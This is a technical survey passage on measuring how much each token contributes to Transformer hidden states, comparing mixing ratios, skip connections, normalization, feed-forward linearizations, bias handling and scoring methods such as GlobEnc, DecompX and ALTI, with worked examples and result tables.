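The average hardly depends on the text or the training run. For BERT-base it was 18.5% on film reviews, 18.3% on sentence pairs from ten genres and 18.6% on news. The 25 retrained copies averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

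Within a model, the ratio tends to fall from early to late layers. Its rank correlation with layer depth was −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. Masked tokens are an exception, with ratios of 19 to 30% in the middle and later layers of BERT-base, compared with 15 to 20% overall. This makes sense because the model has to infer the missing word from the context.

Context also contributed more to common words than to rare ones in BERT-base and BERT-large. The correlation between frequency rank (1 for the most frequent word) and mixing ratio was −0.54 and −0.71, respectively. But the correlation was close to zero in BERT-medium and positive in the three smallest models, so this pattern isn't a general property of the architecture.

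### Why attention adds so little

A position in BERT-base with the average ratio of 22.3% has an own part about 3.5 times as long as everything it gets from other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues offer two explanations for this. One is that the value and output matrices shorten the vectors they multiply. For a random input, the expected factor is roughly

‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖ ≈ √(σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / √d

where the σ's are the singular values of the combined transformation, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions. This treats all heads as if they had the same attention weights, which they don't, so it is only a rough estimate. The table compares it with the mixing ratio after normalization.

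| Model | Layers | Estimated length factor | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 1.86 | 37.3% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 1.24 | 26.4% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 1.31 | 27.2% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 0.87 | 18.7% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.88 | 18.8% |
| BERT-large | 24 | 0.80 | 14.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 1.30 | 16.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 0.94 | 19.7% |

Among the BERT models, the mixing ratio is higher where the factor is higher. RoBERTa-base doesn't fit this pattern, because its matrices lengthen vectors but its mixing ratio is lower than BERT-base's. The factor for BERT-base is also too close to 1 to explain much of its low mixing ratio. If the combined contribution from other tokens were 0.88 times as long as the token's own part, the ratio would be 47%, far above 22%.

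Most of the reduction must therefore come from elsewhere. Kobayashi and colleagues also attribute it to their earlier finding that heads put much of their weight on tokens with short transformed vectors. Averaging contributes too, because the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length.

The table also shows that the ratio in BERT seems to depend on depth rather than width. BERT-medium has twice as many layers as BERT-small, with the same width and number of heads, and its ratio is much lower. BERT-mini and BERT-small have the same number of layers but different widths, and their ratios are almost equal. In RoBERTa, however, the deeper of the two models has the higher ratio.

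Deeper models can still mix more in total. If each layer of BERT-base passes on 81.2% of what it receives at the same position, only about 8% stays at its original position through all twelve layers. The same rough estimate gives 2% for BERT-large, with 85.1% per layer, and 39% for the two layers of BERT-tiny.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low mixing ratio explains why removing or altering attention weights often does little harm to performance. This is plausible for the average head, but only attention moves information between positions, so a short vector from another token may still carry the information that determines the prediction.

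### Counting skip connections along a path

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead start from the output in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*. Their target score is the difference between two logits, for example "is" minus "are" at a masked position. They treat the network as a graph in which a path leads from an input word through one hidden state per layer to that score. The influence of a path is the product of the derivatives along it, averaged over inputs on a straight line from the mask token's embedding to the actual word's embedding. A word's total influence is the sum of the influences of all paths from it.

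An average sentence has more than 10¹¹ paths if one distinguishes between attention heads, which is far too many to list, so Lu and colleagues search greedily. They start with all paths from a word to the score and choose the hidden state in the next layer that carries the most influence. They keep that choice and repeat the procedure layer by layer to the top. Then, for each step between the chosen hidden states, they determine whether the influence passes mainly through the skip connection or through one of the attention heads. This gives a single path per word. For words with a negative influence, they search for the path with the most negative influence instead.

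They applied this to six grammar tasks with 1,000 sentences each, using a BERT model with six layers and eight heads per layer, and to 220 short film reviews, using BERT-base. Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the extracted paths, and attention heads made up the rest. This percentage is a count of nodes, so it doesn't measure how much of the information went through skip connections.

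In a twelve-layer model, a path that changes position once uses eleven skip connections and one head, so 92% of its nodes are skip connections. But its influence is a product of factors from the head and every skip, so setting any one factor to zero makes the influence zero. There is therefore no sensible way to credit 92% of the influence to the skips.

In Lu and colleagues' example sentences, such as "the farmer that the … [is/are] …", the subject's influence stays at its own position through skip connections until the last layer, where head 5 moves it to the masked verb. Over six layers, this path has five skips and one head, so skips make up 83% of it, the highest share possible in this model for a path between two positions. An average of 75.4% would correspond to about 4.5 skips and 1.5 heads. That average is good evidence that the strongest single paths rarely change position and usually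 carry a word's information at its own position for most of the way.

The search also favors the skip connection because it compares the skip with each head separately. Suppose the skip carries 0.15 of the influence between two hidden states at the same position, and each of eight heads carries 0.10. The search chooses the skip, although the heads together carry more than five times as much influence.

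The extracted paths also carry only a small part of the total influence. On the grammar tasks, the paths of positively influential words carried between 14% and 21% of the positive influence. That is a large share for one or two millionths of all paths, but most of the influence runs along paths that the 75.4% figure doesn't cover. For the film reviews, the extracted paths carried only 1%.

An intervention gives more direct evidence that skip connections matter. Lu and colleagues kept only the nodes on the positive paths and replaced all the others with zeros. Accuracy was then 56% to 89%, depending on the task. When they also replaced each skip connection on these paths with all the heads of the same layer, accuracy dropped to 48% to 58%, about chance level, even though many more nodes were kept.

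So heads can't replace the skip connections in a trained BERT. This doesn't show how much of a word's influence passes through the skips, because removing them also disrupts the normalization. In the toy example, removing C's skip term tripled everything else, and a model that wasn't trained on such hidden states may fail for that reason alone.

The accuracies for the paths themselves are also hard to interpret. On one task, choosing between "himself" and "herself", the reduced model scored 89% and the intact model 73%. Lu and colleagues had kept the words that push toward the correct answer and dropped those that push against it, a selection that requires knowing the correct answer.

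### Hidden states that grow with depth

Hidden states in pre-norm models can grow with depth. StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023) measured this growth in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the hidden state increases by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, growing almost fivefold over those 36 layers.

In most of the other models tested, the length grew exponentially over long stretches. It grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models and fell in places in some EleutherAI models. The length also followed irregular curves at the first position and at padding positions.

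To make the hidden state 4.5% longer, a layer must add a vector at least 4.5% as long as the hidden state, and that minimum is enough only if the vector points in the same direction. A vector at right angles would have to be about 30% as long, since √(1 + 0.30²) ≈ 1.045. StefanHex and TurnTrout found that the real additions were too short to produce the observed growth at right angles, so they must point partly along the existing hidden state.

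How the growth of the accumulated sum affects a layer's relative contribution depends on whether later layers also write longer vectors. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) argues that the sum's length grows in proportion to the number of layers, steadily diluting each layer's contribution. If every block added a vector of the same length in the same direction, the tenth addition would make up 10% of the total so far, and the eightieth only 1.25%. The report also observes that later layers learn to produce larger outputs to have any influence over the sum.

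When hidden states grow exponentially, as in GPT-2 XL, the vectors that layers add grow in proportion. A late addition is therefore as large a share of the hidden state as an early one was when it was added, but the early one's share shrinks as later layers add longer vectors. Suppose other tokens add a vector of length 3 to a hidden state of length 10, and many layers later they add one of length 15 to a hidden state of length 50. The mixing ratio is 23% both times, but the skip path carries both vectors to the end unchanged, so the late one is five times as long in the final sum. Comparing contributions from different layers of a pre-norm model therefore requires their lengths in the final hidden state, not their mixing ratios.

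StefanHex and TurnTrout prefer the explanation that the growth lets a model overwrite old information. A block receives only the normalized hidden state, so it can't determine the length of the vector needed to cancel an old one exactly. It is easier to write a longer vector that makes the old one small by comparison. At the first position, the hidden state is the same in every text, so the model can learn the right length and cancel the old vector. This is consistent with how massive activations disappear near the end of the stack.

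They traced at least part of the growth to the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the combined value and output matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random vectors of a standard size into the feed-forward blocks, the outputs grew at the observed rate between layers 30 and 43. But random vectors also produced much longer outputs than real hidden states did, about five times longer for attention. They suggested that real heads may put a lot of weight on the first token, whose transformed vector may be short. Later work on attention sinks found this pattern in other models.

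The training task, like the placement of the normalization, is a reason to doubt that the 18.8% holds for a current language model. Kobayashi and colleagues measured only masked language models and left other arrangements of skip connection and normalization for future work. They point out that BERT receives most of its input words unmasked and is trained to reproduce them, which makes it useful to preserve a token's own information. A model that writes from left to right is trained to predict the next token at every position, so preserving the current one is less useful.

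To measure the ratio in such a model, one would use the pre-norm terms:

rᵢ = ‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ‖ / ( ‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ‖ + ‖aᵢᵢ + xᵢ‖ )

The first position can attend only to itself, so its ratio is exactly zero in every layer. Including it lowers the average, especially for short texts, so it needs separate treatment.

### Designs that replace the fixed skip

Both the toy example and the pre-norm calculation assume that the model adds xᵢ with a weight of 1. Some designs change this. Highway networks, which *Attention Residuals* presents as an early generalization of the skip connection, compute

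x′ = (1 − g) ⊙ x + g ⊙ F(x)

where F is a block and g holds a learned gate between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. Tracing such a network requires one extra step per block, which is to multiply every earlier contribution by 1 − g and every new one by g. The gates depend on the input, so one has to fix them at their observed values, like the denominator of the normalization.

Hyper-connections go further and keep several hidden states per token, called streams. With n streams stacked as the rows of a matrix X, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, give the update as

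X′ = R X + pᵀ F(q X)

The row vector q combines the streams into one input for the block, p distributes the block's output over the streams, and the n × n matrix R mixes the streams. Xie and colleagues write q, p and R as H with the labels "pre", "post" and "res". In the original version, all three contain a learned constant part and a part computed from the current hidden states. An ordinary skip connection is the case of one stream with R, p and q all equal to 1.

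Here the skip path changes the vectors it carries forward. A vector written in layer 3 reaches layer 10 multiplied by the R matrices of all the layers in between. In a model with 27 billion parameters and no restriction on R, Xie and colleagues found that this product could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000. The product's entries can also be negative, which can reverse the sign of an early contribution. Measuring lengths alone would miss this reversal, which can decide whether the contribution raises or lowers the target score.

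Xie and colleagues' own design, mHC, prevents the amplification by requiring the entries of R to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old streams, plus the block's output. Because the columns sum to 1, mixing also leaves the total over all streams unchanged:

total of X′ = total of X + (p₁ + … + pₙ) F(q X)

The total across streams thus still has an ordinary skip connection, with a weight on each block's output. A trace must also follow the individual streams, because the next block reads a combination of them determined by its own q. Suppose there are two streams, and R keeps 70% of each and exchanges 30%. A vector that starts in the first stream is split 70/30 after one layer and 58/42 after two. A block that then reads only the first stream receives 58% of the vector, although the total still contains all of it.

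For either version, a tracer has to store n contribution vectors per source token instead of one and multiply them by R at every block. It makes sense to measure their lengths in the combined vector qX, since that is what the block receives. Ignoring R would be a mistake. When Xie and colleagues added the three mappings one at a time, R alone lowered the training loss by 0.022, out of a total reduction of 0.027.

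Models with several streams are already in use. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four streams and a modified form of mHC. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts two interventions to such models. One switches off chosen parts of the network, and the other, activation patching, copies internal values from one run of the model into another.

The design in *Attention Residuals* drops the running total. Each block reads a weighted sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks:

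hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ→ₗ vᵢ

Here v₀ is the embedding and vᵢ is the output of block i, with attention and feed-forward blocks counted separately. Block l compares one learned query vector with each normalized vᵢ. A softmax then turns the results into weights, which are positive and sum to 1.

This brings the original problem with attention maps back in a new place. The normalization keeps long outputs from automatically getting large weights, but the weights still multiply the outputs at their full length. An example with invented numbers:

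| Source | Length | Share of lengths in an ordinary sum | Depth weight | Weight × length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | 20% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 36% |
| Early block | 2 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 21% |
| Late block | 6 | 60% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 43% |

The late block has the smallest weight and contributes the longest vector. A map of the depth weights would put it last.

Tracing tokens through such a model requires keeping a separate decomposition of every earlier output and recombining them for each block, with the weights fixed at their observed values. A single running decomposition can't be updated from block to block, because two successive blocks may weight the same output quite differently. The token's own part is now the weighted sum of everything in the earlier outputs that came from the token itself, rather than an unchanged xᵢ.

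Keeping all earlier outputs takes a lot of memory, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes, so large models use a version that needs less. It divides the network into groups, sums the outputs within each group as usual, and applies learned weights only to the group totals, the embedding and the unfinished total of the current group. In the Kimi Team's experiments, about eight groups gave most of the benefit. In the model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each group covers four Transformer layers. That model also has a learned gain in the normalization before the depth weights, which can let an output's length influence its weight again. The developers kept the gain because it improved performance.

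The Kimi Team reports that the grouped version matched the training loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. In a model with 48 billion parameters, the block outputs stayed bounded in size with depth. If that holds in other models, early contributions should be less diluted than in an ordinary pre-norm model, though the depth weights can still suppress them.

You can't always tell from a model's name which kind of skip connection it has. The Kimi Team tested its design on the Kimi Linear architecture, but Raschka, in an article also called *Attention Residuals*, points out that the publicly released Kimi Linear model uses ordinary addition. Tracing the released model therefore doesn't require depth weights.

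## Adding the feed-forward block

The decomposition so far covers only the first half of a layer. The second half, the feed-forward block, holds about two-thirds of the layer's parameters in typical models (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*). The block processes each position separately, but the vector it receives is already a mixture of information from different tokens, so it can still change how much each token contributes to the hidden state.

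### How the block changes the shares

Suppose the vector entering the block is the sum of (2, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B. If the matrix W₁ halves the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 4, the two parts become (1, 0) and (0, 4), and A's share of the summed lengths falls from 67% to 20%. This split is exact, because a matrix multiplies a sum term by term.

The activation function comes next, and applying it to a sum generally doesn't give the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. If A contributes 3 to a coordinate and B contributes −4, the sum is −1 and ReLU returns 0, so A's contribution is lost because B's negative contribution outweighs it. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

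BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out close to zero. If A contributes 2 and B contributes −1, the block computes GELU(1) = 0.84, whereas GELU(2) + GELU(−1) is about 1.80.

### Replacing the curve with a straight line

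The simplest approach is to leave out the feed-forward block but keep the skip connection and normalization around it, as Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) did in *GlobEnc*. The parts then no longer add up to the layer's output, because the block's own output vector is missing.

To include the block, one can use the same trick as for the normalization, which is to compute a factor from the whole sum and apply it to every term. Let zⱼ be token j's part of one coordinate, z the sum of all parts and g the activation function. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, a method that carries contribution vectors through the whole model, use the slope of the line from the origin to the observed point:

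part of token j = zⱼ · g(z)/z

For GELU, this slope is Φ(z), so it lies between 0 and 1. For ReLU, it is 1 if the coordinate is on and 0 if it is off.

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) instead uses the tangent to g at the observed point z. Token j gets zⱼ · g′(z), where g′ is the derivative of g. The tangent usually doesn't pass through the origin, which leaves a constant, g(z) − z · g′(z), that isn't assigned to any token.

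Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that averages the derivative while the input grows from a baseline to its actual value. With a baseline of zero, the calculation for one coordinate is

part of token j = zⱼ ∫₀¹ g′(tz) dt = zⱼ · ( g(z) − g(0) ) / z

Since g(0) = 0, this is exactly the slope from the origin. DecompX and the decomposition by Kobayashi and colleagues therefore use the same formula at the activation function, and differ only in where the biases go. Kobayashi and colleagues nonetheless describe DecompX as using a coarse linear approximation and their own decomposition as free of approximation.

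For the GELU example, the results are as follows, rounded to two decimals:

| Method | A (contributes 2) | B (contributes −1) | Constant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU applied to each part | 1.95 | −0.16 | none | 1.80 |
| Slope from the origin, or integrated gradients | 1.68 | −0.84 | none | 0.84 |
| Tangent | 2.17 | −1.08 | −0.24 | 0.84 |

The tangent can reverse the signs of contributions, because GELU slopes slightly downward over part of the negative range. If A contributes 1 and B contributes −2 to GELU's input, the slope from the origin gives 0.16 and −0.32, while the tangent gives −0.08 and 0.17.

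All of these linear versions are exact in the sense that the parts add up to what the block computed. Many other splits have the same sum, so exactness doesn't show that a split is the right one. The Shapley value, for example, averages the change a token makes over every order in which the tokens could be added. In the ReLU example with 3 and −4, it assigns 1.5 to A and −1.5 to B, which also add up to 0. The slope assigns 0 to both tokens, although removing B would raise the output from 0 to 3.

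Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether this choice matters in practice. On ten short texts run through the two-layer BERT-tiny, Shapley values and integrated gradients gave similar estimates of how much each component changes the shares. This is a small test of a summary figure, so it doesn't rule out large differences for single tokens. A bigger test would be slow, because the Shapley calculation took more than 15 minutes for a text of 15 tokens, compared with less than a second for integrated gradients.

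Another weakness, which Mickus and Vázquez (2023) point out in *Why bother with geometry?*, is that the slope depends on the entire hidden state, so a token's part reflects all the tokens mixed into that state, not just the one it is credited to. They used the tangent method to divide hidden states in translation models into parts from the source sentence, the translation so far and the biases. The measurements could differ more between training runs on one task than between models trained on different tasks. By contrast, the mixing ratio of a single attention block hardly changed over 25 retrained copies of BERT-base. A share measured after several layers of linearized blocks in one model may therefore not hold for a retrained copy.

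Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU, which current language models use, among the functions their method covers, but SwiGLU multiplies two transformed copies of the input, so no single slope describes it. For a simple example that ignores the gate's nonlinearity, suppose token A contributes 2 to the gate and nothing to the other copy, while token B contributes 3 to the other copy and nothing to the gate. The product is 6. Fixing the gate at its observed value gives B all 6, while integrated gradients from zero give each token 3. The two methods therefore disagree about whether A contributed at all, even though both sets of attributions sum to 6.

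Including the block also takes much more computation. An ordinary run passes one vector per position through it, while a decomposition passes one for each pair of position and source token. A text of 122 tokens therefore requires 14,884 vectors instead of 122. Kobayashi and colleagues consider their method computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters. Some researchers avoid the non-linear block by replacing it with a transcoder, a trained substitute with more interpretable parts.

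### Where the biases go

Almost every step in a layer adds a constant that does not come from any token. Attention has the biases bᵥ and bₒ, each normalization has β, and the feed-forward block has b₁ and b₂. Kobayashi and colleagues originally divided bᵥ among the tokens in their norm-based analysis, but now keep it separate.

Oh and Schuler also keep the biases separate, in one running vector that passes through every layer as if it were another source token. They add the constant terms from the tangents to the same vector. This is the most transparent choice, but it means that part of every logit is not attributed to any token.

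The bias b₁ needs more care than the others because it is added before the activation function. Suppose tokens A and B each contribute 1 to a coordinate. With b₁ = −1, the sum is 1, and ReLU passes all three terms on. With b₁ = −3, the sum is −1, and ReLU outputs 0, which removes both tokens' contributions to that coordinate. The slope calculation therefore has to include b₁, even if the final scores leave out b₁'s own contribution.

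DecompX offers two options. One is to leave the biases out of the contribution vectors, which then no longer add up to the hidden state. The other, called AbsDot, divides each bias b among the tokens according to how strongly their vectors vₖ align with it:

share of token k = |b · vₖ| / Σⱼ |b · vⱼ|

For example, let A's vector be (2, 0), B's (0, −1) and the bias (1, 1). The absolute values of their inner products with the bias are 2 and 1, so A gets two-thirds of the bias and B one-third. Their vectors become (2.67, 0.67) and (0.33, −0.67). B gets a share even though its inner product with the bias is negative, because the rule uses absolute values. Modarressi and colleagues chose the rule based on preliminary results, apparently without a deeper reason.

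Omitting the biases from DecompX changed its results in a masking test only slightly. In one example from the paper, the tokens kept the same ranking without the biases, but separators and other special tokens received disproportionately large scores. The masking test can't detect this error because it never masks special tokens.

### GlobEnc and the two normalizations

GlobEnc handles a post-norm layer as follows. Let uⱼ be token j's part of the vector u that leaves the attention block, after its skip connection and normalization. The layer's output is LN( u + FFN(u) ), and GlobEnc assigns token j

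γ ⊙ ( uⱼ − m(uⱼ) ) / s( u + FFN(u) )

The feed-forward block affects only the denominator, which is the same for every source token at a given position, so it doesn't change the shares there. The skip connection around attention adds a vector only to the token's own part, but the one in this formula carries a mixture of source tokens and adds a part for each of them.

Modarressi and colleagues took the length of each vector and combined the layers by rollout. They compared the resulting scores for the classification token with gradient×input, which multiplies each input embedding by the derivative of the class score and takes the length of the result. They tested BERT-base, BERT-large and ELECTRA-base, a model of similar design trained to detect replaced words. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and recognizing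 hate speech (HateXplain). The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, computed for each text and then averaged.

| What the score includes | BERT-base, SST-2 | BERT-base, MNLI | BERT-base, HateXplain | BERT-large, SST-2 | ELECTRA, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Weights, equal mixing with the skip | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 | −0.25 | −0.37 |
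| Weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Lengths, equal mixing with the skip | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Lengths, actual skip | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Lengths, skip and normalization after attention | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

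Most of the improvement comes from vector lengths and the actual skip connection. Equal mixing captures little of the skip connection's benefit, and with attention weights it can even lower the correlation.

In the second-to-last row, agreement with gradients drops sharply when the normalization after attention is added, even though this makes the account of the layer more complete. The agreement recovers when one also adds the skip connection and normalization around the feed-forward block. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalizations have extreme gains in the same coordinates but in opposite directions, and they suspect that the effects partly cancel.

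In the toy case from the previous section, gains of 2 and 0.5 moved B ahead of C. If the feed-forward block adds nothing and the next normalization has gains of 0.5 and 2, the shares return to what they were before the first normalization, with C ahead of B. An analysis that stopped between the two normalizations would make B look like the main source.

The collapse can't be blamed on rollout alone. Modarressi and colleagues also compared single-layer results with the derivatives of each output vector with respect to each input vector, using 256 film-review examples. Stopping after the attention normalization again gave much lower agreement. The derivatives took about two hours to compute, compared with five seconds for all the other methods.

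The 18.8% mixing ratio for BERT-base also comes from this halfway point. It correctly describes the input to the feed-forward block, but it doesn't measure mixing at the end of the layer.

### What agreement with gradients proves

The gradient passes through every part of the network, including the feed-forward blocks and the classifier that GlobEnc leaves out. An attribution that correlates with gradient×input at 0.77 probably isn't missing anything large, and a fall to −0.21 is a good reason to look for a mistake. But gradient×input is itself an attribution method, not a known correct answer. It measures sensitivity to very small changes in the input, and this sensitivity can be close to zero for two words that are each enough for the prediction. Taking the length of the gradient×input vector also removes the sign, so a word that lowers the predicted class's score can rank as high as one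 that raises it.

A low correlation is just as hard to interpret. Oh and Schuler measured how much the next token's log probability falls when they subtract an earlier token's contribution from the logits. In the 125-million-parameter OPT language model, this measure correlated only weakly with gradient norms. They note that the gradient of a log probability approaches zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token, so gradient norms then understate the importance of every earlier token. This problem should matter less for GlobEnc's comparison, which ranks tokens within one text.

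The correlations therefore can't show whether GlobEnc's last step is an improvement. The step raises the correlation by 0.03 to 0.14 across the nine combinations of model and task, compared with using only lengths and the skip connection. This could mean that the attribution is more faithful, or only that it is more similar to gradients.

The DecompX experiments provide a more direct test. Modarressi and colleagues added the linearized feed-forward block to GlobEnc, replaced the top-scored tokens with mask tokens and averaged AOPC over the masking levels. These are their results for BERT-base, including QNLI, a question-answering task:

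| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| Gradient×input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |

Including the feed-forward block helps on all four tasks, but by only 0.005 to 0.035. The last row also shows why gradient×input is a poor standard of correctness. On SST-2, it does about as well as plain GlobEnc but worse than ALTI (0.416), another vector-based method that leaves out the feed-forward block. An attribution method that matched gradient×input perfectly would therefore also do worse than ALTI.

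### How the rest of the layer cancels the block's effect

What happens after the block helps explain the small gain. Kobayashi and colleagues computed a map of contribution lengths for every pair of tokens, before and after each component. They measured the change as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two maps, so 0 means the component did not change the order of the contributions. They applied this measure to eleven BERT and RoBERTa models and to small versions of GPT-2 and OPT.

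The feed-forward network changed the map by an average of 0.21 per layer in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The largest changes were in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2. The normalizations changed the map more, by an average of 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. But the map after the following skip connection and normalization again differed little from the map before the feed-forward network, so most of the network's effect on the shares was gone by that point.

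Part of the reason is that, in most layers, the vector on the skip path is more than twice as long as the one the feed-forward network outputs, so adding the skip vector pulls the shares back toward their earlier values. The effect is weaker in layers 10 and 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the feed-forward network changes the map most.

(The formula in their appendix adds the skip vector only to the token's own part. Since the skip path carries a mixture here, every source token should get its part, and without this the parts don't add up to the output. If the measurements followed the printed formula, the figures for the skip connection would be off.)

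The normalization removes much of the rest. The feed-forward network writes unusually large values in a few coordinates, and the normalization's learned gain tends to be small in those same coordinates. In the layers where the feed-forward network matters most, the correlation between gain and output size ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT-base and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. It was much weaker in the two RoBERTa models, between −0.28 and 0.01, though the rank correlation was also strong in those models.

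These few coordinates produce most of the measured change. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gains (about eight of 768), the change made by the feed-forward network fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. A decomposition that stops right after the network would therefore show large shifts that the next step mostly undoes, much like one that stops after the attention normalization.

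The network seems to favor certain pairs of tokens. The pairs it amplified most included pieces of the same word, compounds such as "soap" and "opera", and fixed expressions such as "rather" and "than". Co-occurrence doesn't explain this, since the correlation between amplification and how strongly two tokens co-occur on Wikipedia was only 0.06 to 0.14 in BERT-base. The categories are less certain, because the researchers chose them after looking at strongly amplified pairs, and one researcher did all the labeling.

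A feed-forward block can change what a hidden state encodes, and therefore the prediction, without changing each token's share of that state. So when Kobayashi and colleagues take the cancellation as a sign that the layer does redundant work, they are right at most about the shares.

In GPT-2, the cancellation is also less permanent than in BERT. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so the normalization in question belongs to the next layer and affects only the input to its attention block. The skip path still carries the feed-forward output at full size, including the few very large coordinates, and later blocks with different gains can use it.

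## Turning contribution vectors into scores

A decomposition gives each source token a vector, but ranking the tokens requires a single number for each. Most of the results so far are based on the vector's length, which does not reflect its direction.

Let zⱼ be token j's contribution vector at some position, and y the sum of these vectors. Suppose the target score reads y along a fixed direction w, so that the score is the inner product y · w. Then

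y · w = Σⱼ zⱼ · w

and token j's part of the score is zⱼ · w, which can be positive or negative. This is the signed projection. (Strictly, it is the projection multiplied by the length of w.)

In the toy case, C's state after attention and the skip connection is (0.74, 2.10). If the target score is the first coordinate, w is (1, 0):

| Token | Contribution vector | Length | Signed projection |
|---|---|---|---|
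| A | (0.14, 0) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B | (0.60, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | (0, 2.10) | 2.10 | 0 |

C's vector comes almost entirely from the skip connection. It is 3.5 times as long as B's but adds nothing to the target. The projections add up to exactly the score, 0.74, while the lengths add up to 2.84, which is more than y's length of 2.23.

### Closeness to the sum

A projection needs a target, and someone describing a hidden state in layer 5 may not have one. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, compare each vector with the sum instead. Their method, ALTI, gives token j the score

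max( 0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − zⱼ‖₁ )

and divides it by the total over all tokens, so that the scores add up to 1. Here ‖·‖₁ is the Manhattan length, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. A zero vector lies at distance ‖y‖₁ from y, so the score measures how much closer to y the token's vector lies than zero does.

In the toy case, ‖y‖₁ is 2.84. B's vector is at distance 0.14 + 2.10 = 2.24 from y, so B scores 2.84 − 2.24 = 0.60. A scores 0.14 and C scores 2.10, so the shares for A, B and C are 5%, 21% and 74%. These match the shares by length because every vector here lies along one coordinate and none points against the sum.

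Ferrando and colleagues replaced length for two reasons. First, transformed vectors point in many different directions, especially in early layers, so two vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how much they resemble the output. Second, some coordinates of a hidden state are far larger than the rest, and Euclidean length squares every coordinate, so a few of them can determine the result. For example, (3, 0, 0, 0) is longer than (1, 1, 1, 1) by Euclidean length (3 against 2) but shorter by Manhattan length (3 against 4).

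We can compute the difference ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − zⱼ‖₁ one coordinate at a time, comparing each coordinate z of zⱼ with the matching coordinate y of the sum. If z has the same sign as y and is no larger in magnitude, it adds |z|. If it has the opposite sign, it subtracts |z|. If it has the same sign but is larger in magnitude, it adds 2|y| − |z|, which shrinks as |z| grows and becomes negative once |z| exceeds 2|y|.

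### When contributions cancel

If A's transformed vector is instead (−0.8, 0) and everything else stays the same, A contributes (−0.56, 0), B still contributes (0.60, 0), and the sum is (0.04, 2.10).

| Token | Length | ALTI, before dividing by the total | Signed projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| C | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0 |

ALTI gives A a score of zero because A points away from the sum. It also gives B a score of zero because B overshoots the sum, which has only 0.04 in that coordinate. The formula therefore returns 0.08 − 0.60 = −0.52 for B, and the maximum raises this to zero.

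All three columns are correct, but they measure different things. The lengths measure how much each token sent to C's position. ALTI measures what is left there afterwards, and the vector a later layer receives as input, (0.04, 2.10), contains almost no trace of A or B. The projections measure how each token affects the target. If the attention weights stayed fixed, removing A's vector would raise the target from 0.04 to 0.60, and removing B's would lower it to −0.56. The signs of the projections are needed to explain why the target is so close to zero.

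### What closeness gains over length

In a direct comparison, Ferrando and colleagues scored every layer of BERT and RoBERTa by length or by closeness and combined the layers by rollout. They then ran a deletion test, averaging the fall in probability over removal levels up to half the text (higher is better):

| Text | BERT, length | BERT, closeness (Euclidean) | BERT, closeness (Manhattan) | RoBERTa, length | RoBERTa, closeness (Euclidean) | RoBERTa, closeness (Manhattan) |
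|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, short film reviews | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.308 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.266 |
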